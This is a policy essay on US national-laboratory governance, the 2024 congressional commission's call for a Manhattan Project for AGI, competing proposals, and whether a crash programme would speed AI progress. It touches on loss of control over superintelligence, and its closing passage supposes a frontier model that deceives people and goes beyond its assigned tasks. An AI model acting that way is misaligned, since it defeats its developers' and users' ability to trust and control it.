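The operating contract sets most of the terms of the arrangement. At the Energy Department's federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), it is also the "sponsoring agreement" that makes the laboratory an FFRDC, under a clause in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2024). It must state the laboratory's purpose, what happens to the assets if the relationship ends, and whether the laboratory may work for anyone else.

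The government rewrote the wider rules for these centres in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* (2025), keeping the main features of the old rules. Agencies apply the new text through temporary "deviations" while formal rulemaking continues, as the law firm Schwabe explains in *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

An FFRDC receives inside information from its sponsor, and in return it must avoid conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to the sponsor. It cannot bid against companies for ordinary federal contracts, but it may do work for other agencies if no company offers that work. Before each renewal, the sponsor must consider whether it still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, and whether the laboratory has stayed independent and up to date in its field. The sponsor also needs enough expertise to judge the results, which is a demanding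 requirement for an agency that wants a laboratory because it lacks experts.

An FFRDC may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation authorises it, though Los Alamos does make plutonium cores for warheads. It is unclear how this rule would apply to an AI model, because a model is very expensive to train but almost free to copy.

The sponsor sets the objectives, but each laboratory can also fund some research of its own choosing through an overhead charge on the work it does for its customers. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) puts this spending at $1.01 billion across the 17 laboratories, or 4.25% of their cost base of $23.7 billion. At Los Alamos the share was 5.54%, or $227 million for 443 projects. The Atomic Energy Commission started the practice to keep the laboratories intellectually lively, let them react quickly to new developments and help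 them retain good people. The practice is meant to protect research like Neddermeyer's early work on implosion.

These funds suit exploratory work. The average project cost about $380,000 in the year, far too little to train a frontier model. Laboratories also don't have complete freedom over the money, because the department must review and agree to every project before work begins.

### The laboratories are no longer small

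Los Alamos National Laboratory has long been large. Its *2025 Economic Impact on New Mexico* reports 16,487 employees, not counting contractors, and a budget of $5.28 billion for fiscal year 2025. That employee count is more than two and a half times the workforce of April 1945. An undated page from the laboratory gives a lower total workforce of about 14,150 and lists almost 900 facilities, 13 of them nuclear, on nearly 40 square miles. Replacing the whole plant would cost $39.1 billion.

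Some of the other laboratories are still small. Ames Laboratory in Iowa, which works on materials, had the equivalent of 306 full-time employees and operating costs of $64 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the National Laboratories' *FY23 Lab at a Glance* (2025). The 17 laboratories together employ more than 50,000 people, according to an undated Energy Department count.

The table uses figures from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). They cover only the department's own funding, not payments for work done for other customers. The last two rows are sums of the figures for individual laboratories.

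| Laboratory | 2025, enacted (millions of dollars) | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Alamos | 4,986 | 5,125 | 6,754 |
| Sandia | 3,564 | 3,205 | 3,976 |
| Livermore | 2,815 | 2,646 | 3,204 |
| The other 14 | 10,610 | 10,436 | 9,046 |
| All 17 | 21,975 | 21,413 | 22,979 |

The 2027 request would raise the combined budget of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore, by 27% and cut that of the other 14 national laboratories by 13%. An increase in total laboratory funding can therefore obscure cuts at most of the laboratories that do open science.

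Los Alamos is also much less of a general research laboratory than its reputation suggests. Nuclear weapons account for 86% of its 2027 budget request and the Department of Energy's science programmes for 0.61%, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, a chart by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Weapons work includes a good deal of science, so the 0.61% understates how much research the laboratory does. But most of its budget of roughly $5 billion a year already has a purpose, and a new AI programme could not simply take it over.

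### The argument over supervision

In January 2014 Congress ordered a review of the 17 national laboratories' mission, size, performance, governance and oversight. The *Interim Report* explains that the Secretary of Energy and Congress agreed to split the review into two phases because it had so much to cover in about a year. In its final report, the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015) found that the laboratories were vitally important but had not realised their full potential. One of the report's six themes was "rebuilding trust".

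Conover (2016) reported in *Making the National Labs More Effective* that the commission's co-chair, T.J. Glauthier, put it more bluntly to Congress, calling the relationship between the department and its laboratories "broken". Ambrose (2016), in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*, described the report as the latest in a long series of studies to reach that conclusion, and the department largely agreed with it. Since studies keep finding the same problem and the department keeps agreeing, the cause is probably more than a few bad managers.

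An expert panel quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* thought that the best sponsors set only a laboratory's research objectives ("the what") and let the laboratory work out "the how". NASA comes fairly close to this with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars and had the laboratory build and operate it. At the Energy Department, by contrast, closer oversight led to complaints about micromanagement and lost flexibility.

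The 2015 commission also urged the department to stop the backlog of deferred maintenance from growing and to publish each laboratory's overhead rates. A permanent laboratory predictably ends up with old buildings that it has to maintain, whereas the Manhattan Project could build plants quickly and leave their upkeep to its successors.

The Department of Energy has reasons to watch the laboratories closely. It owns the sites, some of which hold plutonium and weapons designs, and must answer to Congress for the money. Its financial officers must certify every year that each laboratory's self-directed research stayed within the legal limit, and the department says it reviews each of those projects to make sure they comply with its policy. Past failures are another reason. After security lapses at the weapons laboratories in the late 1990s, Congress put them under a new agency within the department,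 the National Nuclear Security Administration. Further management failures at Los Alamos led the department to open the operating contract to competition, and the University of California's 63 years as sole operator ended in 2006.

The department may supervise laboratories more or less strictly depending on the work they do. According to E&E News, the commission's co-chairs testified that the laboratories under the department's Office of Science, which do mostly open research, tended to have a less "broken" relationship with the department. An AI laboratory that held dangerous models would probably receive stricter supervision.

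### What a laboratory needs

A permanent laboratory needs a question that will still matter in twenty years, but it can start with less established science than a crash programme needs. Los Alamos opened before anyone knew how to make a plutonium bomb work, and the design its scientists had counted on failed.

A national laboratory's funding can be modest at first but has to continue, which is harder than the phrase "long-term sponsorship" suggests. A sponsor can commit to a laboratory for five years at a time, but Congress votes on the funds every year. Marshall (2025) reported in *DOE labs eye 3,000 job cuts over Trump funding rollbacks* that laboratory officials were considering more than 3,000 layoffs in July 2025 because of budget cuts. More than a third would have been at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado. A laboratory doing AI research would also have to keep replacing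 its computers.

A national laboratory's staff need decent pay, some freedom to choose problems, and colleagues worth talking to. The contractor arrangement helps with pay, but the government can still interfere, as it did at wartime Los Alamos. Scientists there tolerated the isolation because they thought the work was important and the country was at war, so a peacetime laboratory can't count on the same tolerance.

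Los Alamos strictly guarded its work from outsiders but let the scientists inside discuss it openly. This arrangement suits research that depends on people from different fields solving problems together, but it makes the choice of whom to let in critical.

A laboratory's legal authority comes from ordinary law, through a sponsor, a contract and an appropriation. It neither needs nor gets wartime powers, so it cannot requisition a company's chips or staff, and it is still bound by the limits on competition and manufacturing.

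*Oversight* is the condition that the existing laboratories meet most fully, through their sponsors, annual reports to Congress and repeated outside reviews. The risk is almost the opposite of the Manhattan Project's, in that officials who do not understand the research well enough to judge its results may check the paperwork instead.

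## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence

### A forecast, then a recommendation

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay with a chapter on a government AI project. He presented the project mainly as a forecast. He expected bigger computers and better software to produce models that could do every kind of intellectual work within a few years, and thought officials who understood this would not leave such models to start-ups. He predicted that between late 2026 and 2028 a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would go up at record speed. The secrets of AGI would then need the same protection as the blueprints of a bomber or a submarine.

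By December 2026 no such move had taken place, although the period he gave had only just begun.

The idea reached Congress in November 2024 through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who had spent two decades as a congressional aide, told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues. All 12 members voted for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which made 32 recommendations and listed the AGI programme first among the ten it marked as most important. They voted on the whole report, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each member felt about AGI.

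### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It named two specific steps.

Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings in the government's Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and manufacturers must fill DX orders before commercial orders for the same part.

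The DX rating is the part of the plan most like the original Manhattan Project, since Groves could claim the highest priority, AAA, for any order that needed it. But Groves competed for copper and steel mostly with firms that were not building atomic bombs, whereas nearly all the buyers of advanced AI chips are AI companies. A DX rating would therefore mostly decide which AI companies got chips first. It might help them more in getting transformers and turbines, which other industries also want.

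The rest of the plan has little in common with the Manhattan Project. In the 1940s the government owned the plants, controlled the essential patents and was the only customer. The commission did not ask for state ownership of models or data centres, and it named no director, site, budget or deadline. Kuiken told Axios that the work would have to go through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. They did, but DuPont worked for a fee of one dollar and gave up its patents, while an AI company under the commission's plan might keep the model and sell it to other customers.

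The definition of AGI is also a problem. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), the technology chapter of the commission's report, defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all ..." and would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that matched a competent professional in every field would meet the first criterion but not the second. The difference would matter a great deal in a contract, because someone would have to decide whether the company had delivered.

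### The argument for a race

The commission did not set out its reasoning step by step, but the recommendation depends on four claims:

1. AGI would give the country that has it a decisive advantage.
2. China is racing to build it.
3. The country that gets there first will keep its lead.
4. A state programme would get there sooner than companies working on their own.

The commission offered almost no support for the claim about speed. In the same chapter, it linked the dominance of OpenAI, Google and Meta partly to their access to computing power, and it criticised China's state-directed innovation as inefficient. Whether a US programme would be faster depends mostly on chips and people. The other three claims are about rivalry between states, and they would still need to be true even if the programme were fast.

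### Would AGI be decisive?

The USCC's evidence is about AI in general rather than AGI. The commission cited a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and listed military uses such as unmanned vehicles, data processing and decision-making. All of that could be true without AGI being decisive, because a country can gain enormously from a technology while its rival gains nearly as much.

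One objection is that inventing a technology matters less than using it. Chessen and Martell (2025) reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" in their Lawfare article, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. They draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national technological power depends mainly on how far a technology spreads through the economy and society. On this view, a country that uses fairly good AI in its factories, hospitals and army could outdo a country that has the best model but does not use it widely.

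Ding's argument may apply less well to AGI than to earlier technologies. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and learn new skills, and an AI that met the commission's definition could do much of that work itself. Even so, fast growth alone wouldn't give AGI's owner the decisive advantage that the race argument assumes. For that, AGI would have to let its owner overpower a rival, for example by disabling the rival's weapons or networks, before the rival had AGI too, and the commission did not try to show that it would.

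### Is China racing?

The commission described a 2017 Chinese government plan to make the country a leader in AI by 2030, a state-backed chip fund that raised $47.5 billion in 2024, and about $6.2 billion of government investment in a programme of data centres in western China. It counted roughly 50 Chinese companies developing AI models.

None of this is specifically about AGI. In its full report of almost 800 pages, the commission mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said when the report came out that China was "racing towards AGI", but the commission published no evidence of that. The 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $138 billion at the exchange rate the commission used. A government that expected machines to do all intellectual work by then would presumably have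 set a higher target.

The chapter also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes AI models that "transmit algorithms into text". These basic errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the chapter behind the commission's top recommendation, though they have no bearing on China's intentions.

Kuiken argues that the United States should not wait for proof. He told Axios that Americans should assume China's level of advancement could surprise them at any time, and should not rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. His argument has some merit. Germany and Japan never found out about the original Manhattan Project, so a lack of public evidence doesn't rule out a secret Chinese one. In January 2025, two months after the commission's report, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with a model close to the best US ones.

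But DeepSeek's model was evidence of a Chinese company's abilities, not the Chinese state's intentions. An argument for racing without such evidence would justify a race against any capable rival at any time. In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the country built up its forces. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

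In April 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use rather than aim for AGI, and were developing everything from chips to applications (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He was talking about policymakers, so Chinese companies may have other aims.

In USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), the commission's own researchers similarly described how Chinese developers release open models, which factories can run with less computing power. The factories then produce industrial data that help China build better AI. The researchers warned that China could gain an advantage this way even if US export controls limited the computing power it has for training. A US programme to reach AGI first would do little to prevent this.

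In November 2026, a joint report by House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were already widely used across the US economy. The models were cheap and performed nearly as well as frontier models. The committees described this as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on China. They also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

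The best recent sign of a change is a set of proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, which USCC noted in its China Bulletin of 10 November 2026. If China stops giving its best models away, that will suggest its government has begun to treat them as strategic assets. For now, the public evidence shows strong state support for a competitive AI industry, but not a crash programme for AGI.

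### Does the first to arrive stay ahead?

USCC supported the idea of a lasting lead mostly with evidence that the United States already had a lead, which American companies had built without a Manhattan Project. USCC cited estimates that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips and at least one or two years behind in AI models.

An American lead might not last long. The same chapter reports that by June 2024 some analysts thought two Chinese models had, by some measures, matched GPT-4, about 15 months after OpenAI released it in March 2023. If the House Homeland Security Committee is right about extraction, that gap may be hard to widen, because each American advance gives Chinese developers something better to copy. They can put many questions to an American model and train their own on the answers, which requires access to the product but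 no spying. A secret project with no public product would prevent this, but the commission did not propose one.

The better argument for a lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. Sebastien Laye, an economist who wrote the Washington Examiner article on Operation Warp Speed, uses the name AIR-10 for an automated researcher that would make ten years of progress in one. Suppose the United States built one six months before China. In those six months, it would make progress that would previously have taken five years. China would then start using its own AIR-10 and progress at the same speed, but remain six months behind.

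The lead would therefore become enormous in capability but would still last only six months. To make it permanent, the United States would have to use those months to stop China from following, and the speed-up would have to be real, even though experiments still need chips and time. The nuclear precedent is not encouraging, because the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet programme.

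### What would a rival do?

If a short lead would let the United States overpower China, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop the American project before it finished. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a threatened state to begin with spying, then use cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and if necessary bomb data centres. The result would be a stand-off in which no state can safely bid for dominance because its rivals can wreck the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

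A public Manhattan Project for AGI would make this worse, because it would reveal its aim and concentrate the work in data centres that satellites can see. Groves ran the original project in secret, and neither Germany nor Japan had a practical way to bomb its plants in Tennessee.

The threat might not hold an American project back. Cyberattacks might only delay it, and bombing a data centre in the United States would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Much progress in AI also comes from better software, which satellites can't detect, so China might not know when to act. But the project would still be dangerous, because leaders who can't tell how close a rival is may attack too early, and they would be most tempted to do so when the project seemed about to succeed.

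Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind a race to build superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give decisive military power, racing to build it raises the risk of war with a rival that fears defeat. A race also leaves less time to make sure people can control the system. And if the project succeeds, whoever directs it will hold so much power that winning could damage the democracy the project was meant to protect.

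Katzke and Futerman also think superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", in which each country would prefer that nobody raced, and races only because it doubts that the other will hold back. If so, ways to check what the other side is doing could make restraint possible. Supporters of the race instead see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises of restraint are worthless.

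When asked about loss of control, Kuiken said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," though he accepted that there were risks to confront along the way. His answer addresses who should have AGI if somebody can control it, but the owner's nationality would offer little protection if nobody can.

His stronger reply would be that nobody can yet reliably check whether a rival has stopped, and that a country that held back alone might lose everything. This is a serious worry if China really is racing, but that is the claim with the least evidence.

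### Buying AI without running the industry

Even if AGI mattered enormously to national security, the government might not need to run its development. Armies depend on electricity, steel, jet engines and computers, and governments buy most of these from private industry. A stealth bomber contains many ordinary materials and parts. The secrets are mostly in its design and the last stages of production, so the government can protect those and leave the rest of the supply chain fairly open. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls nearly every step, starting with the fissile material.

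Aschenbrenner's forecast assumes that AGI will be like the atomic bomb. If it turns out to be more like electricity, armed forces will have to combine it with their own data, tools and plans before it is useful in war. They already know how to keep those secret, so the Pentagon could buy the same models as everyone else and protect only what it built with them.

The comparison with electricity fails if a model is dangerous as soon as someone runs it. Attacking a power grid takes little military expertise with a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in the grid's software. Models are also easier to steal than power stations, and a thief who copies one gets its capabilities without paying to train it. The government may therefore need to help guard the companies' models even if it is only a customer.

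These objections count more against Aschenbrenner's government-led project than against the commission's plan, which was close to a very large purchase order.

### Apollo, Warp Speed and the Army

Chessen and Martell also want a national programme, but modelled on Apollo. Chessen is a former US diplomat now at the RAND Corporation, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that a programme using the same share of the economy as Apollo or the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $100 billion a year today.

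Their main worry about a secret military project is public trust. By their count, nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet people associated it with weapons and radiation, and its adoption slowed dramatically. They also think the United States could lose a race that depends on building power stations. China plans to build 150 reactors between 2020 and 2035, and each year it adds five times as much power generation as the United States does.

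Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style programme would be public and civilian. It would pay for AI education and for local advisers who help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers. It would fund safety and security research, and technical approaches that companies neglect, in case today's methods are not the best route to AGI. It would also build shared datasets and expand the energy supply. They hope that presenting AGI as peaceful science would reduce the risk of a militarised race with China.

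These are sensible things for a government to do, but a programme for schools, small businesses, energy and AGI would lack Apollo's single goal, so it would be hard to say when it had finished. The peaceful framing also might not reassure China, since Chessen and Martell support the aim of American AI dominance and Apollo was itself part of a race with the Soviet Union.

Laye proposed an alternative in the Washington Examiner, an Operation Warp Speed for AI. The government would define the goal, AIR-10, and set the tests for it. It would fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power and protect companies from foreign spies. Laye was "certain" that this would produce AIR-10 within a year, but gave no supporting calculation.

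The comparison leaves out the most important part of Warp Speed, the early payment for factories. Vaccine makers needed it because they could have lost the money they spent on building them. AI companies already build huge data centres at their own risk, so a similar guarantee would probably change less. Agreed tests and better security might make more difference. In the forecasting exercise that Laye describes, six professional forecasters and five policy experts also identified weak protection against espionage as a gap the government could fill.

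In a CSIS proposal, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen give the Army a supporting role. They argue that AI now relies on known mathematics and model designs, so progress depends more on a broad network of companies than on secluded scientists. They want the Army to speed up contracting and send Reserve and National Guard units to help build data centres and power projects. Teams of counterintelligence and cyber specialists would help protect the sites, and the Army would train soldiers to use AI widely in its work.

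This is fairly close to the Army's role in the 1940s, which was to build and guard the sites. But AI companies already know how to build data centres, so the Army's help with security would probably be more useful to them than its help with construction.

| Plan | Who would do most of the work | What the government would add | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The commission's programme | AI, cloud and data-centre companies | Multiyear contracts and priority for supplies | AGI before China |
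| Apollo-style programme | Companies, researchers, schools and states | Research funding, data, energy and help for users | Trustworthy AI in wide use |
| Warp Speed for AI | Mainly existing AI companies | A definition, tests, security and coordination | An AI that does ten years of AI research in one |
| Army role | Companies with Army support | Builders, security teams and trained soldiers | Secure infrastructure and an army that uses AI |

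### Does the nuclear comparison help at all?

Gibbons argued in September 2026 that comparing AI with nuclear weapons was misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and some members of Congress want to limit that power. The heads of AI companies also decide alone to release models that others might use for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and those decisions could affect millions of people.

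The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear launch does its damage directly, while a released model does harm later, through the many people who use it. Gibbons wants to create time for the government to deal with such threats, and a race to AGI would make that harder. The commission's plan would have given the companies more money and faster supplies and, as far as the recommendation goes, still let them decide when to release a model.

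### What Congress did

By December 2026 Congress had not created the programme. The defence policy bill for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contained a much smaller measure on AGI. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025).

The commission also turned to other priorities. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal to put export controls and sanctions under one body. That year the commission also asked for a large national effort on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI "from Wafer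 to Weights", meaning everything from chips to finished models. In December 2026 Kuiken, by then the commission's vice chair, was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports. Such controls could lengthen the American lead by slowing China down, without a state programme to build AI.

The AGI proposal could still return. Kuiken and another commissioner, Leland Miller, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that they try to raise issues before Congress considers them urgent, and that China policy often becomes law through the annual defence bill.

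The Pentagon's new committee has a more modest job than the project the commission wanted to start. Lawfare reports that it must forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing and plan for systems such as AGI. The law gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee and requires it to meet quarterly, according to a summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027 and should include an assessment of China's progress. Congress would have needed such an assessment in 2024 to judge whether there was a race to AGI.

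## Whether a crash programme would speed up AI: a readiness test and a compute estimate

The commission's case for a race depends on a state programme reaching AGI sooner than the companies would on their own. A crash programme can do that only if extra money speeds up progress and the government can add money or machines that the companies don't already have.

### When a problem is ready for a crash programme

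In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how to tell when AGI is one very large engineering project away. They call this stage the "runway". By then, scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and the remaining problems are well defined and could be solved in a few years with a huge budget.

Whether a field is on the runway depends on what they call the problem's surface area, meaning how easily many people can work on different parts of it at once. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still had no bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew that building one would consist of enriching uranium, working with new metals and shaping explosives, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

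Governments can also wrongly think they are on the runway. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on a computing programme that pursued something like AGI. Levin and Maas think it started far too early.

In 2020 they thought it most likely that AI research had not reached the runway yet. It might have been there already without anyone noticing, if developers could get to AGI just by making existing models bigger. Or there might never be a runway, because AGI would come from one cheap, unpredictable discovery that a large budget would do little to hasten. They proposed six signs to watch for:

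1. Researchers can list the problems that would add up to AGI once someone solved them all.
2. They have a "production function", an estimate of how much better AI gets for a given amount of compute, data or training time.
3. Progress depends more on things money can buy, such as chips, than on rare human insight.
4. There are several ways around each likely obstacle, and teams can try them in parallel.
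5. Researchers find out quickly whether an idea works.
6. Companies and governments behave as if they know how to use far more money.

Much of their evidence that the runway was still some way off came from the sixth sign. No AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. If anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach, one of those companies would presumably have funded the work. By 2026, OpenAI had raised $122 billion in a single round, according to a newsletter item, *OpenAI Closes $122B Round at $852B Valuation*. Investors can be wrong, as DARPA was, but they now behave as though AI labs know what to spend the money on.

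### Physics in 1942 and intelligence now

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, which Martin and Halina published a year before Levin and Maas's paper, argues that the comparison fails because the hard science came before the bomb project. By 1942 physicists had about half a century of atomic and nuclear research behind them, and the project needed very little new nuclear physics. AI researchers do not understand the principles behind intelligence, in animals or in machines, and don't agree on how they would recognise AGI, so a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier investment.

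Other writers give similar histories. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* reports that physicists had worked out the essentials of fission theory by about the summer of 1942, and soon realised that separating the uranium isotopes would be the biggest obstacle. Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, credit the bomb to decades of open science and to the foreign scientists America attracted. They would rather the United States copied that approach than the three-year rush to build the bomb.

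The failure of the plutonium gun in 1944 showed that the physics was not quite as settled as this suggests. But the physicists could measure the problem and knew from theory why it ruled out the design. When something unexpectedly goes wrong in AI development, developers usually have much less theory to explain it.

Martin and Halina are still right that nobody has a good theory of intelligence, but a crash programme may not need one. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists had a proper theory of heat. Funders of a crash programme need to know whether more money will produce more of the result, and they can learn that by measuring.

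### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The most promising measurement is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss for a long text is the average over all its pieces, and a lower number means better prediction.

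In 2020, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and other researchers showed that loss falls in a regular way as compute, data and model size increase. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This relationship between inputs and model strength is at least part of a production function.

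In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), accepted that publishing it would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety standards was more urgent. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of Raschka's example, the models' typical probability for the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

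Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

This is good evidence that pretraining still works, but weaker evidence that a government could get more improvement from it by spending more. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, not spending. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of time. Without that, nobody outside the company can work out how much improvement a given amount of compute produced. The chart is also nearly flat for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,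 which came almost three years later.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, attributes the acceleration to OpenAI fixing the problems that had stopped it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of accumulated research all at once. If that is correct, some of the acceleration is a one-off, and one of the best-funded AI companies could not buy better pretraining until it had worked out what was going wrong. A government in a hurry could face the same obstacle. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

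Loss also only partly indicates what a model can do. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that the capability of open-weight models at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall.

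No one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. A state could probably reach a lower loss by spending more, at least once it had competent people to run the training. But it could not know whether AGI would arrive at a loss of 0.7, at 0.5, or only after some discovery unrelated to loss.

### AI that speeds up AI research

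In 2020 Levin and Maas could reasonably assume that money couldn't reliably buy more human insight, but AI has begun to change that. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese report on Pachocki's post.

The most detailed outside study is of Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main result, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that the company's capability scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and guesses that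 AI itself accounts for about 80% of it.

However, the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The scores cover well-specified tasks, and METR found that AI without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

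*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if the doubling in the pace of AI progress is real. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, the methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Research requires both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

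Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much. That matters for the Manhattan Project model, which relied on bringing scarce experts together. A government laboratory might recruit several hundred excellent researchers and still fall further behind the companies if it had only public models, because the companies use stronger ones internally.

Most of the six signs of readiness are present for AI capability. Money buys chips and now some research labour, several companies are trying different methods, and coding and mathematics tests give quick results. Researchers still lack a complete list of sub-problems and an agreed finish line. AI capability may well be ready for a crash programme, but if it is, companies are already making that push.

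### Safety is not on the runway

The signs look different for alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model, then finds in testing that the model deceives people and goes beyond the tasks they set. The company has the chips, the money and a finished model, but it still can't be sure how to make the model act as intended.

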